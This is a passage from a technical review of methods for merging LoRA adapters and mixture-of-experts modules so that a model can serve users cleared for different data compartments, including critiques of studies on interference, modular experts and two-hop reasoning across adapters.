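Truncation should reduce quality more when more adapters are combined. Five rank-64 adapters can have a combined rank of 320, and cutting that to 64 could discard most of the directions. Joining the factors avoids truncation and adds little overhead, so a laboratory can rule out this cause by testing the joined version at the same scale as the truncated one.

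### Overlapping directions

A popular explanation is that adapters interfere because their updates point in similar or opposing directions. The usual measure is the cosine between two updates, ΔW₁ and ΔW₂, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries divided by the product of their norms. On this view, orthogonal adapters, whose cosine is 0, should combine well.

Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) ran the only study to test this with compartment adapters, *PermDoRA*. They trained rank-16 adapters on top of a shared starting adapter and merged every pair and trio from five SimpleQA subjects. They compared a plain average with a "geometry-aware" one, which scales each update to length 1, averages the directions, and then sets the length of the result separately. They reasoned that if overlapping directions caused the interference, a method that treats direction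 more carefully should do better.

| Base model | Compartments | Accuracy, plain average | Accuracy, geometry-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0.0053 | 0.0053 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 0.0053 | 0.0053 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 0.0124 | 0.0123 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 0.0123 | 0.0122 |

The two methods tied. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that the geometry of the weights is not the main cause of interference, and that interactions in the model's nonlinear layers fit the evidence better.

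The scores are too low to support this. An accuracy of 0.0053 is about one correct answer in 190. When two methods both fail almost completely, a tie doesn't show that they are equally good, because the worse one could hardly score lower. Accuracy also stayed the same when moving from two adapters to three, even though this weakens each adapter and adds another possible source of interference. That also suggests the scores are too low to reveal a difference.

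The single adapters did better than the merged ones, but the paper is inconsistent about how much better. It redefines the UGI as the accuracy with an adapter minus the accuracy without it. For SimpleQA, it gives this gain as 0.1178 in the introduction but 0.0114 in the results table for Llama. Accuracy without the adapter can't be below zero, so the single adapters' accuracy must be at least as high as the gain. Merging therefore lost more than half of that accuracy on Llama if the lower figure is right, and more than 95% if the higher one is. On Mistral, the table gives a gain of 0.0149, and the merged accuracy is about 0.0123. The floor effect may be less of a problem there, but an accuracy of about 1% still leaves little to compare.

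The adapters may also have learned few facts to begin with. Training penalized them for moving away from the shared starting adapter, and their rank was a quarter of the rank Jayaraman and colleagues used.

The comparison also has a weakness that better scores would not fix, because it probably tested mostly two strengths of the same merge. Suppose two updates have the same norm m. The plain average is ½(ΔW₁ + ΔW₂). The geometry-aware method adds ΔW₁/m and ΔW₂/m and rescales the total, so its result is also a multiple of ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ and differs from the plain average only in length, whatever the angle between the updates. If the updates are orthogonal, the plain average has a norm of 0.71m. The geometry-aware merge has a norm of m if it averages the lengths, as the text of *PermDoRA* describes, or 2m if it adds them, as its formula states. Adapters with similar settings and amounts of data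 probably have similar norms, so the experiment was probably close to this equal-norm case.

Neither method makes the updates more orthogonal, so the experiment could not show whether reducing overlap would help. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues report that the two methods differed noticeably only for pairs with a cosine below 0.13, but they plot these differences in ten-thousandths of a point of accuracy. Such a cosine means an angle of more than 82 degrees, so at least some of the adapters were close to orthogonal and still merged badly. This counts against overlap as the only cause, though it doesn't show what the cause was.

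*Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports a stricter test, in image generation, which forced the outputs of different adapters to be orthogonal while the model was running. At each layer, the method randomly assigns each entry of the output to at most one adapter and sets the other adapters' contributions to that entry to zero. It then scales up the remaining entries to compensate for those it removed. For example, suppose two adapters that share the entries equally contribute (2, 1) and (1, −1). If the first adapter is assigned the first entry and the second adapter the second, the remaining entries are doubled and the contributions become (4, 0) and (0, −2). These are exactly orthogonal because their dot product is zero.

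Zhang and colleagues trained an adapter for each of 30 objects with SDXL, an image model, then merged all 435 pairs and generated four images per pair. Five people compared the results, and the majority decided each case. They preferred the plain sum to the orthogonal version in 81.3% of cases, mainly because the images looked better. The orthogonal version removes entries at random, which can itself reduce image quality, so the fairer comparison is with a version that does the same without making the adapters orthogonal. Raters preferred the orthogonal version in 52.7% of those cases, a very small advantage. All the methods conveyed similar content according to an automatic measure. Zhang and colleagues conclude that orthogonality alone doesn't keep the concepts separate.

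The adapters in this study learned the appearance of objects, and they were so redundant that the objects remained recognisable even when the researchers removed 90% of an adapter's output entries. An adapter that has memorised thousands of unrelated facts may be more fragile. In a smaller result for language models, Aharon and colleagues found that merging with updates made orthogonal by projection scored about two points higher on GSM8K than a plain sum. That modest gain is in general ability, and it doesn't show whether the method would preserve compartment knowledge.

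Orthogonal updates can still interfere because they can act on the same part of the input. For example, if ΔW₁ has rows (2, 0) and (0, 0), and ΔW₂ has rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), they have no nonzero entry in common, so their cosine is 0. But both multiply the first component of the input. If a question about training data produces the input h = (1, 0), the first adapter alone contributes (2, 0), and adding the second, the optimisers adapter, changes the total to (2, 1). The optimisers adapter therefore changes the answer to a question that isn't about optimisers.

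The quality lost on a training-data question therefore depends on the size of ΔW₂h, the optimisers adapter's response to that question. The cosine between the updates doesn't measure this. The laboratory could run questions from each compartment through the model and compare how strongly the right and wrong adapters respond. This would take one pass per question and no correct answers, but whoever runs it would need clearance for both compartments.

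### Interaction in nonlinear layers

At one linear layer, the contributions of two adapters add up. But a whole language model isn't linear, so the combined effect of two adapters can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

For example, Llama's feed-forward layers multiply two intermediate results, the gate and the up projection. Suppose that for some input both equal 1, so the product is 1. The training-data adapter raises the gate by 2, and the optimisers adapter raises the up projection by 2. With either adapter alone, the product is 3 × 1 = 3, a change of 2. With both, the product is 3 × 3 = 9, a change of 8, which is 4 more than the sum of the separate changes. The extra 4 comes from multiplying one adapter's change by the other's, so it did not arise when either adapter was trained. No comparison of the two updates' directions would have predicted it, because the adapters changed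 different matrices.

Each layer's output also feeds into the next layer. An adapter for Llama-3.1-8B changes all 32 layers, and its part in each layer was trained on the outputs of the layers before it. When a second adapter changes those outputs, the first receives inputs that differ from its training inputs. Small differences in early layers may grow or fade in later ones, and neither adapter's training controls which happens.

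Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues favour this explanation, but they reach it by ruling out overlap, and their results are too close to zero to rule out anything. A direct measurement is possible. For a given question, one records the model's internal state at the last layer four times: with no adapter (h₀), with each adapter alone (h₁ and h₂), and with both at the same strengths as before (h₁₂). The interaction is

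h₁₂ − h₁ − h₂ + h₀.

In a linear model the interaction would be zero. In the feed-forward example it is 9 − 3 − 3 + 1 = 4, the unexpected part of the change. If the interaction is large on the questions that the combined model gets wrong and small on those it gets right, nonlinear effects are a likely cause of the errors. None of the experiments on compartment adapters reports this measurement.

The evidence therefore supports only a rough ranking of the causes. Truncation was probably a small part of the loss with two compartments. Dilution fits the collapse of joint activation well and is the easiest cause to test. Similar directions in the weights may do some harm, but making adapters orthogonal has brought little benefit so far. Nonlinear interaction must occur to some extent, but nobody has measured how much of the loss it causes.

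### Why pooled training copes with the same conflicts

Compartments can conflict even when a union adapter trained on them succeeds. In *Co-Adaptive Multi-Task LoRA*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained single adapters for Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B on five subjects at once: general knowledge, maths, code, reasoning and medicine. During training, they computed each subject's gradient, the direction of weight change that improves that subject fastest. When every subject had an equal share of the training data, 41% of the pairs of subjects had gradients with a negative cosine, so a step that helped one tended to harm the other. Joint training can correct this harm in later steps, whereas merging starts from finished adapters.

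Training on one subject can also help with another. Maths and reasoning improved when the adapter learned both, while code and general knowledge interfered slightly. To exploit this, the team built CoDA, which regularly adjusts each subject's share of the training data and its weight in the loss. CoDA runs a few hundred unlabelled examples from each subject through the model. It uses the model's confidence to estimate how much the model still has to learn in each subject, and shifts in the model's internal states to identify which subjects are changing it in compatible ways. Subjects that are still improving and compatible with the others get a larger share.

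The proportion of conflicting pairs fell from 41% to 24%, and CoDA used half the data but achieved better average results than equal shares. Equal shares waste training because some subjects stop improving sooner than others. Code stopped improving after about 30% of the training, while knowledge and reasoning improved until the end.

These tests measure skills more than recall of particular documents, so the percentages may not apply to secrets. Still, the results suggest that the laboratory shouldn't pool the researcher's two compartments and train on them in fixed proportions. If her optimisers compartment is small and quickly learned, continuing to train on it at the original rate would leave too little time for the training-data compartment.

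## Can adapters be trained so that any permitted combination works?

Unlike pooled training, merging can't repair conflicts between adapters, but the laboratory could try to make conflicts less likely. It would still train each compartment's adapter separately, using a method that makes the adapter easier to combine with others later.

### What training may share

Ordinary multi-task training tunes all parameters jointly on data from every task. With compartments, a training step may combine data from two compartments only if the result is restricted to people cleared for both. Let D(θ) be the set of compartments whose data influenced some parameters θ. The system may load θ for user u only if u is cleared for every compartment in that set, that is, if D(θ) ⊆ S_u. This rule covers routers, mixing weights and shared layers as well as adapters.

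*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) sets two similar requirements for organisations that want to build a model together without sharing data. Nobody should need joint access to all the datasets, and removing one owner's module must completely remove that owner's data. A method can meet the first requirement and fail the second. For example, if the owners train separately and a coordinator averages their attention layers, nobody sees all the data, but the averaged layers depend on every dataset.

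Anything that comes only from the base model or public text is safe to share, including starting weights, random seeds and training schedules.

### Protecting the base model's main directions

Chen and Tan (2026), in *HiP-LoRA*, argue that ordinary LoRA updates often change the directions that matter most to the base model. Several adapters together can then damage abilities that all of them rely on. Their method starts with a singular value decomposition of the base matrix W and keeps its strongest pieces, 32 by default. Each adapter's update then has two parts:

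ΔW = U diag(φ) Vᵀ + (I − UUᵀ) BA (I − VVᵀ).

U and V contain the output and input directions of those 32 pieces. The first part can only strengthen or weaken each piece by an amount φᵢ. The second part is a low-rank update that neither reads from nor writes to the main directions. Training also adds the penalty λ Σ wᵢφᵢ² to the loss, where wᵢ is larger for stronger pieces.

Suppose W is diag(10, 1) and the method protects only the strongest piece, which connects the first input to the first output. The first part of the update can change the top-left entry, with a penalty, and the second part can change the bottom-right entry. Neither part can change the two off-diagonal entries, which would connect the main direction to the remaining one. If the method protected both pieces and used the default weighting, the penalty for a given change would be ten times as large in the first piece as in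 the second.

The decomposition depends only on the base model, so all compartments can share it. Computing it for Llama-3.1-8B took 18 minutes. Chen and Tan trained four rank-16 adapters on general instructions, science questions, school maths and code, then added all four at full strength without further training.

| Test | LoRA alone | LoRA merged | HiP-LoRA alone | HiP-LoRA merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
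| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 37.3 | 31.4 | 39.4 | 37.0 |
| ScienceQA | 92.3 | 32.2 | 94.1 | 79.1 |
| GSM8K | 55.6 | 25.1 | 57.4 | 49.6 |
| HumanEval, one attempt | 29.5 | 17.0 | 31.5 | 27.8 |

Across six measures, three of them versions of HumanEval, the mean drop was 20.2 points for LoRA and 5.4 points for HiP-LoRA. With TIES merging, the mean drops were 13.8 points for LoRA and 4.7 points for HiP-LoRA.

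Chen and Tan also count a merge as failed if any task falls below 90% of its single-adapter score. They report that TIES merges failed 38% of the time with LoRA and 4.5% with HiP-LoRA, and that plain sums failed 62% and 6.8% of the time. The mean drops are better evidence than these failure rates, because the rates for plain sums don't fit the scores in the table. HiP-LoRA's merged adapters kept on average only 84% of their science score and 87% of their maths score, so most of those merges should have counted as failures.

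The comparison methods also cast some doubt on the explanation. A version that barred any change to the main directions had a mean drop of 9.2 points. PiSSA, an earlier method that starts training from those same directions, dropped only 7.7, so avoiding them can't be all that matters. The proposed method also leaves the adapters free to conflict in the remaining directions, which they all share.

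A laboratory would have to change one detail, the tests used to choose the penalty's strength. Chen and Tan chose it partly by checking how well the model retained its scores on other tasks, and they tested on the same four tasks they later merged. The laboratory should use public tests instead, because testing the optimisers adapter on reinforcement-learning secrets would let one compartment influence another's adapter.

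### Training with parts of the adapter switched off

Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Come Together, But Not Right Now*, keep the ordinary LoRA adapter and change how it trains. Their method, CoTo, randomly switches off the adapter in some of the model's layers. At step t of T, each layer's part of the adapter is active with probability

p(t) = 4t/(3T) for the first three quarters of training, and 1 after that.

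LLaMA-2-7B has 32 layers, so the adapter is active in about 16 of them three eighths of the way through training. Each layer's part of the adapter must learn to work with whichever other parts are active. Zhuang and colleagues argue that this spreads the learning more evenly across layers and makes separate training runs reach solutions that average well. When they trained two adapters on the same commonsense tasks from different random seeds and mixed them equally, accuracy was 79% with CoTo and 39% without it.

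They then merged seven adapters for different language tasks, such as judging grammar, spotting paraphrases and classifying sentiment. The table gives average accuracy on those seven tasks and two related ones.

| Merging method | LLaMA-2-7B, ordinary | LLaMA-2-7B, CoTo | LLaMA-2-13B, ordinary | LLaMA-2-13B, CoTo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the A and B matrices separately | 47.17 | 58.53 | 49.86 | 66.84 |
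| Average the products BA | 56.84 | 56.66 | 69.35 | 67.05 |
| LoRA-LEGO | 62.21 | 67.19 | 70.27 | 71.57 |

The gain from 47.17% to 58.53% was measured with the flawed shortcut of averaging A and B separately. When Zhuang and colleagues averaged the products of A and B instead, CoTo didn't help the smaller model and lowered the larger one's score by 2.3 points. CoTo did help both models with LoRA-LEGO, which groups similar components from different adapters before merging them.

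CoTo needs no other compartment's data and shortened one LoRA training run from 7 hours 38 minutes to 7 hours 5 minutes, so it is easy to try. It trains an adapter to work when parts of itself are missing, but the researcher needs hers to work alongside a second adapter. The laboratory could train for that directly by randomly switching on adapters it had trained on public text, though Zhuang and colleagues did not test this.

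### Separate experts around a public model

FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is modular from the start. It is a mixture of experts, a model with several parallel versions of each feed-forward layer, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Each data owner starts from the same public model and trains an expert in three steps:

1. Copy the public model's feed-forward layers, so that there are two identical experts.
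2. Freeze the original expert and the shared attention layers.
3. Train the copy on the owner's data, together with a list of numbers rᵢ that controls when the router uses it.

For a token with internal state x, the router scores expert i by the dot product rᵢ · x. The vector rᵢ starts as an average embedding of the owner's documents, and training then adjusts it against the public expert's vector, which stays fixed. Each owner's expert trains without the other owners' experts, so FlexOlmo subtracts a little from every private expert's score to make the router less likely to choose it by mistake.

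The full router is a stack of these lists. To serve the researcher, the laboratory would stack the lists for the public, training-data and optimisers experts and load only those experts. No parameter in the resulting model would depend on the other two compartments. The shared public expert also keeps the private experts compatible.

Shi and colleagues first combined a public expert with experts for maths, educational text and code. The table gives average scores over 24 tasks.

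| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 |
| Best single expert (maths) | 42.5 |
| Average of separately trained models' weights | 39.6 |
| Weighted average of their predictions | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo without training against the public expert | 38.8 |
| FlexOlmo | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo with extra router training | 47.8 |
| Mixture trained on all the data, using twice the compute | 51.5 |

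Keeping the data separate therefore lowered the score by 4.8 points compared with unrestricted training on the same amount of data. With equal compute, the unrestricted mixture was trained on half as much data and scored 46.3.

The extra router training adds 1.1 points but breaks the rule about shared parameters. Each owner trains a classifier to find public documents that resemble its private ones, and the router then trains on every owner's selection, which depends on the private documents. If the reinforcement-learning compartment's classifier selected public papers on one neglected technique, for example, the router might reveal the laboratory's interest in it. The laboratory should use the untuned version for anyone who isn't cleared for every compartment.

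FlexOlmo also worked when it combined eight experts. Without extra router training, the maths score fell from 53.1 with only the maths expert and the public model to 52.1 in the full combination, and code fell from 21.0 to 18.6. News writing rose from 77.7 to 78.2, but poetry fell from 67.5 to 60.1. These losses are much smaller than those from merging compartment adapters, perhaps because the router can give an expert a large weight on the tokens that suit it. Removing the news expert made news writing worse and had little effect on other tasks.

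The experts are much larger than adapters, though. The eight-expert model has 37 billion parameters, including 7 billion from the public model, so each of the seven added experts has about 4.3 billion. Each takes up 8.6 gigabytes, roughly a hundred times as much as a rank-16 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B. Each was also trained on 50 billion tokens, far more text than most compartments are likely to contain.

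### Smaller experts

Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) show in *FlexMoRE* that most of this size is unnecessary. They took six FlexOlmo experts, subtracted the public expert's weights from each, and compressed the differences with truncated SVD. The result is a set of low-rank adapters with a FlexOlmo router. Each compression uses only one private expert and the public one, so it keeps the compartments separate.

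With the best rank for each expert, the combined model scored 47.18 on average, compared with 45.46 for the full-size experts, and had 10.75 billion parameters instead of 33.27 billion. Compression did little harm, though the small improvement may be partly luck because Pirchert and colleagues chose the ranks using the same benchmarks they report.

The best ranks ranged from 16 for creative writing to 2,048 for maths and academic papers. Scores on reasoning tests benefited from higher ranks than scores on knowledge tests did. The knowledge tests covered general knowledge, so they don't show what rank an adapter needs to memorise a compartment's documents. The method also starts with full-size experts and compresses them. Pirchert and colleagues say one could train low-rank experts directly, which would be cheaper for the laboratory, but they tested only compressed ones.

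### Adding new behaviour

Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) found in *Train Separately, Merge Together* that frozen shared layers cause problems when experts have to learn new behaviours. Their system, BAR, adds experts for maths, code, tool use and safety to a model that has already learned to follow instructions. With shared layers frozen, the tool-use expert scored 20.3, because it couldn't learn the special tokens that mark a tool call. When the layers that handle the model's vocabulary could also change, it scored 46.4. Reinforcement learning on maths made no progress until the attention layers could change too.

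BAR therefore lets each expert's training change the shared layers, averages the changed layers afterwards, and trains a router on a 5% sample of the fine-tuning data from every domain. The table shows the results as Morrison and colleagues added experts.

| Latest expert added | Maths | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 57.9 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 69.5 |
| Code | 58.5 | 48.1 | 19.9 | 72.4 |
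| Tool use | 56.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |

The model kept almost all of its earlier skills. The full model averaged 49.1 across seven categories, close to the 50.5 that Morrison and colleagues got by retraining on everything. Averaging the weights of whole models that had gone through the same stages gave 6.5. However, BAR needs most of its experts active. Its average was 48.2 with four of the five but fell to 36.8 with three.

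The averaged layers and the router both depend on all four domains, so removing an expert would leave traces of its data in them. The laboratory could avoid this by averaging the layers and training a router separately for each clearance set, using only the permitted compartments. For two compartments and a public expert, a router in a 32-layer model with internal states of 4,096 numbers has 3 × 4,096 × 32 = 393,216 parameters. Training it takes far less compute than training a union adapter, but the number of routers would grow with the number of clearance sets.

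The laboratory may not need any of this if its compartments contain only documents. Morrison and colleagues suggest that feed-forward layers store knowledge well, but that new behaviour requires changes to other parts of the model. The laboratory could use public data to teach the base model to reason and use tools, then freeze the shared layers and train each compartment's expert on its documents.

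### Usable subsets can still share secrets

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) trains a mixture of 128 experts that still works well when most of them are missing. During training, the model routes all the tokens in a document to experts from the same limited pool, and the size of the pool varies at random. Experts for similar subjects end up grouped together. Keeping only the most relevant quarter of the experts lowered scores on exam questions by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 10 for an ordinary mixture.

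This saves memory but doesn't isolate compartments, because the attention layers, the router and one always-active expert learn from every document, and several subjects can use the same experts. The laboratory could still use EMO for its public base model.

Wang and colleagues object that designs like FlexOlmo need someone to divide the data into fixed domains, which is difficult and limits performance. A laboratory with compartments largely avoids the difficulty because its access rules already divide the data, but the fixed domains still limit performance.

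| Method | Uses several compartments' data together? | Shared router or joint tuning? | Most modules combined | Merging or mixing tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-LoRA | No | No | 4 | Skills and exam questions |
| CoTo | No | No | 7 | Language skills |
| FlexOlmo | No | Optional, on selected public text | 8, including the public expert | Skills and general knowledge |
| FlexMoRE | No | No | 7, including the public expert | Skills and general knowledge |
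| BAR | Yes, for the router | Yes | 5, including the original model | Mostly skills |
| EMO | Yes, throughout | Yes | Subsets of 128 | Skills and exam questions |

### Evidence on memorised facts

The researcher needs her adapters to recall what particular documents contain, and few of these experiments test that. Chen and Tan did use HiP-LoRA to change 1,000 facts in a model. It succeeded on 89.2% of them, compared with 86.4% for LoRA, and did less damage to unrelated answers. To count as a success, an edit only had to make the new answer more probable than the old one. All the edits were in one adapter, so the experiment doesn't show whether facts survive a merge.

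Shi and colleagues measured verbatim recall as a privacy risk. They gave models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 maths documents and checked whether any of ten attempts closely reproduced the text that followed. An ordinary model trained on the maths data reproduced 1.6% of the documents, FlexOlmo with its maths expert 0.7%, and the public model 0.1%. Such recall would be useful to someone cleared to read the documents, but FlexOlmo had less than half as much as the ordinary model. The lower recall could come from combining the maths expert with other experts or from freezing the attention layers, which training could change in the ordinary model.

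*Memory Adapters Enable Fast, Flexible Knowledge Unlearning in LLMs* (Grimes, Kuo and colleagues, ICML 2026) takes a more direct approach. A memory adapter confines what the model learns from each training sequence to its own small set of parameters. An operator can then switch off any combination of documents, and can choose a different combination for each query in a batch. The laboratory could therefore switch off a misfiled memo without retraining the whole compartment.

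But storing each document's parameters separately doesn't guarantee that they are independent. If the parameters for one memo are active while the model learns a second, the second memo's parameters may adjust to the first memo's contents. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to switch off every other compartment's parameters during training. Grimes and colleagues report "empirically strong" results on TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors. TOFU mainly tests whether a model can forget some of the facts it has memorised, while the researcher needs accurate recall of the documents that remain.

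The laboratory could test recall by repeating the SimpleQA experiment with two compartments. It could train one set of adapters with HiP-LoRA and another as FlexOlmo-style low-rank experts, each with its own part of the router. If either set came close to the union adapters' utility gap of 0.59, the laboratory could serve pairs of compartments without training a union adapter for each pair.

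## Can a combined model answer questions that need facts from two compartments?

Recalling a fact from either of two compartments is easier than drawing a conclusion that needs a fact from each. Suppose a second researcher at the invented laboratory has clearance for training data and reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning compartment records that a training run called Heron uses problems from a collection called Marl. The training-data compartment records that a filter called Brook cleaned Marl. The model only has to recall one fact if she asks which collection Heron uses, or which filter cleaned Marl. But if she asks which filter cleaned Heron's problems, it has to recall that they come from Marl and then that Brook cleaned Marl.

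This is called a two-hop question, and Marl is the bridge between the two facts. A model may recall both facts perfectly and still fail to connect them.

### Why adding adapters doesn't chain their facts

In *Position: Pause Recycling LoRAs*, Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) argue that combining separately trained adapters rarely produces this kind of reasoning. Their proof uses a model with one layer and one attention head, which gives equal weight to the tokens it reads. The layer is extremely wide, and its weights are random and fixed except for an output matrix W, which adapters can change. Each adapter makes the smallest change to W that gives one prompt a new answer.

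Let a(p) be the list of activations that prompt p produces. The adapter's update is then

ΔW = (new answer − old answer) a(p)ᵀ / ‖a(p)‖²,

where each answer is a list with a 1 for the entity it names and 0 everywhere else. For prompt p, the adapter replaces the old answer with the new one. For a different prompt q, it makes the same replacement at strength

s = a(p) · a(q) / ‖a(p)‖²,

which is larger the more the two prompts have in common. For the researcher's question, the argument goes as follows:

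1. The reinforcement-learning adapter has learned to answer "Heron, collection" with Marl.
2. The training-data adapter has learned to answer "Marl, filter" with Brook.
3. The researcher's question amounts to "Heron, collection, filter". It overlaps with both learned prompts, so both adapters respond in part, say at strengths 0.7 and 0.6.
4. The sum raises the score of Marl by 0.7 and that of Brook by 0.6. The correct output would raise only Brook.

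Giving the training-data adapter more weight would put Brook ahead, but not because the model had connected Brook to the run in the question. Suppose another run, Kestrel, uses a collection called Chalk, which a filter called Dune cleaned. The researcher's question mentions neither Marl nor Chalk, so the training-data adapter raises Brook and Dune equally, whichever run she asks about. Chen and colleagues make the same argument about learned weights and routing, because these only change how strongly each adapter responds.

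The proof doesn't rule out chaining in real language models, which have dozens of layers. An early layer could retrieve Marl and a later one could look up its filter. The proof also doesn't show that separate training is the problem. In the same one-layer model, a single adapter trained on both facts would also produce a mixture, because no later layer could use the first answer to find the second.

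### Tests with invented facts

Chen and colleagues also ran experiments on models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They made up 100 chains in which one person is married to another, who lives in a certain city. The researchers trained one rank-16 adapter on the marriages and another on the cities, then combined the two either by averaging or with Arrow, a routing method that favours the adapter whose main direction best matches the model's current internal state. They then asked the models where someone's spouse lives. No combination reached 10% accuracy, even when the model was prompted to reason step by step.

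Adding a third adapter, trained on the answers to the two-hop questions themselves, raised Arrow's scores to between 73.5% and 100% when the names were real. But the model then only had to recall an answer it had already seen in different words. To benefit from this, the laboratory would have to write down every useful conclusion in advance.

Combining more adapters didn't solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues combined five adapters for single relations with five for two-hop questions, then tested the combined model on a pairing of relations that none of the two-hop adapters had been trained on. The best score was 21.1%, with the 70-billion-parameter model.

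Accuracy rose sharply when both adapters also learned from worked examples about other people. Each example gave the first fact, then the second, then the conclusion. The table shows Arrow's accuracy on questions about real names with made-up relationships. The last column shows results for a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained to imitate the written reasoning of its R1 model.

| Extra training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 Llama-70B |
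|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 3.9% | 7.8% | 5.9% |
| Other facts and conclusions, without reasoning | 1.0% | 2.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| The same, with written reasoning | 73.5% | 85.3% | 94.1% | 90.3% |
| With written reasoning, city adapter only | 10.8% | 35.3% | 27.5% | 26.1% |
| Written reasoning that pairs each adapter's relation with a different one | 43.1% | 82.4% | 92.2% | 87.9% |

Writing down the first fact, the spouse's name, probably helps because the model then only has to say where that person lives, which is what the city adapter learned. The router can also favour a different adapter for each step. Averaging can't do this, and it scored at most 14.7% after the same training that brought Arrow to between 73.5% and 95.1%.

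The last row matters most for compartments, because neither adapter was trained on the combination in the test. The marriage adapter was trained on examples about where people's spouses study, and the city adapter on examples about where people's children live. The laboratory could likewise write worked examples about invented runs and datasets and add them to every compartment's training data without sharing secrets between compartments.

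But it should expect lower scores than these. When the test used invented names and the worked examples used real ones, accuracy was 5% to 11% for the three Qwen models and 42% to 65% for the three DeepSeek models. Code names such as Heron and Marl are more like the invented names, because the base model's training data doesn't contain them with these meanings.

Newer studies of merged knowledge adapters mostly do not test whether a model can chain facts from different adapters. *Latent Merger* (2026) merges adapters for several documents, but each question concerns only one document. *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory* (2026) trains an adapter for each entity but reports no result for combining them, because the two-hop questions in its benchmark needed facts that neither adapter held. The paper calls learning which adapters to combine, and with what weights, the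 central open problem.

### Skills are easier to combine than facts

The best-known evidence that merging can produce new abilities comes from LoRA Soups (Prabhakar et al., 2024). LoRA Soups tested its learned merging weights with Llama-7B on GSM-Hard, a set of school maths problems with large numbers. The model could write a Python program to do the arithmetic.

| Adapter | Accuracy on GSM-Hard |
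|---|---|
| None | 5.9% |
| Code | 8.0% |
| Maths | 14.2% |
| One adapter trained on both datasets | 18.8% |
| Maths and code, merged with learned weights | 21.1% |

The merged model's gain was larger than the sum of the two single adapters' gains. If neither adapter made the base model fail on problems it could already solve, the merged model must have solved at least 5% of the problems that neither adapter could solve alone.

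But these problems have no bridge, because neither adapter has to look up something that the other has just retrieved. The maths adapter helps the model work out what to calculate, and the code adapter helps it write the calculation as a program. Some of the merged model's advantage over pooled training also came from answering in the right form. It wrote code more than 99% of the time, while the pooled adapter often failed to.

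Another LoRA Soups test combined an adapter trained on a *Dungeons & Dragons* manual with one trained to follow instructions. The merged model answered questions about the game better than a model trained on the pooled data and most other merged models, but worse than systems that retrieved passages from the manual. All the game facts were in one adapter, so the test doesn't show whether a merged model can connect facts from two adapters. LoRA Soups also reports that pooled training beat every method of merging adapters for three prompt formats.

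The learned-weight method scored 21% with Chen and colleagues' marriage and city adapters, compared with about 4% for the other methods. It learned its weights from half of the two-hop questions, so a laboratory would need similar examples for each pair of compartments.

Skills don't always combine well either. Chen and colleagues trained one adapter on ordinary maths problems and another on problems with one extra condition, then tested the combined adapters on problems with two extra conditions.

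| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 47% | 68% |
| Average | 10% | 24% | 34% |
| Arrow | 9% | 19% | 27% |

The combined adapters helped the general model a little but roughly halved the scores of the two specialised maths models. This drop may be due more to the training data than to combining adapters. The maths models had learned to use code as well as prose, but the adapters' training solutions were all in prose. On the smaller maths model, calculation errors rose from 29% of answers to 56%. When the researchers trained the adapters on reusable code instead and asked the models to use programs, the best combination scored 20% on that model, against 18% without adapters. On the larger maths model, the best combination still scored 40%, against 47% without adapters.

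### A union adapter still needs written reasoning

Chen and colleagues trained a union adapter on both compartments' facts, marriages and cities, in one run. It scored only 0% to 11% on the two-hop questions. They mention step-by-step prompts only for the combined adapters, so the union adapter may have had to answer directly.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about 693 fictional chains of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. For 450 chains, the training data also included two-hop questions, which ask where a person's spouse was born, with and without written reasoning. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts. They recalled these facts perfectly, but without written reasoning they answered the two-hop questions no better than chance.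 When they wrote out their reasoning, all four achieved good accuracy.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model learns to produce the bridge (the name that links the two facts) as an answer in one fact and to recognise it as a subject in the other, and that it may represent these two roles differently. Writing the name down converts one representation into the other. Forcing the model to store the first fact in earlier layers than the second didn't help it combine the two.

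The models did answer some questions directly under two conditions. They could connect facts that appeared together in one training document, and they got about 20% right when they already knew the second fact from pretraining, such as who created a programming language. The second condition is unlikely to help with secrets, because the base model knows neither compartment's facts. But the first suggests that someone with both clearances could improve a union adapter by writing documents that state related facts from the two compartments together, such as a page on Heron that also describes how Brook cleaned Marl.

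Tests with invented facts provide good support for using a union adapter with written reasoning, but no study has tested this approach on two-hop questions that draw on separate compartments of realistic documents.

### Putting permitted documents in the prompt

The laboratory could instead retrieve the relevant permitted documents from both compartments and put them in the prompt. The model would then have the facts about Heron and Marl in the same context.

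In comparisons, models do much better with documents in the prompt than with documents stored in adapters. *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) proposed replacing retrieved text with one small adapter per document. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later tested this method on 300 news articles published after the models' training data ended. Some questions required one fact, and others required several from the same article. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B when it received the correct passages as text, as adapters or as both.

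| Source of the facts | One fact | Several facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 18.0% |
| Summed adapters | 21.7% | 19.0% |
| Text in the prompt | 74.0% | 65.7% |
| Both | 80.0% | 74.3% |

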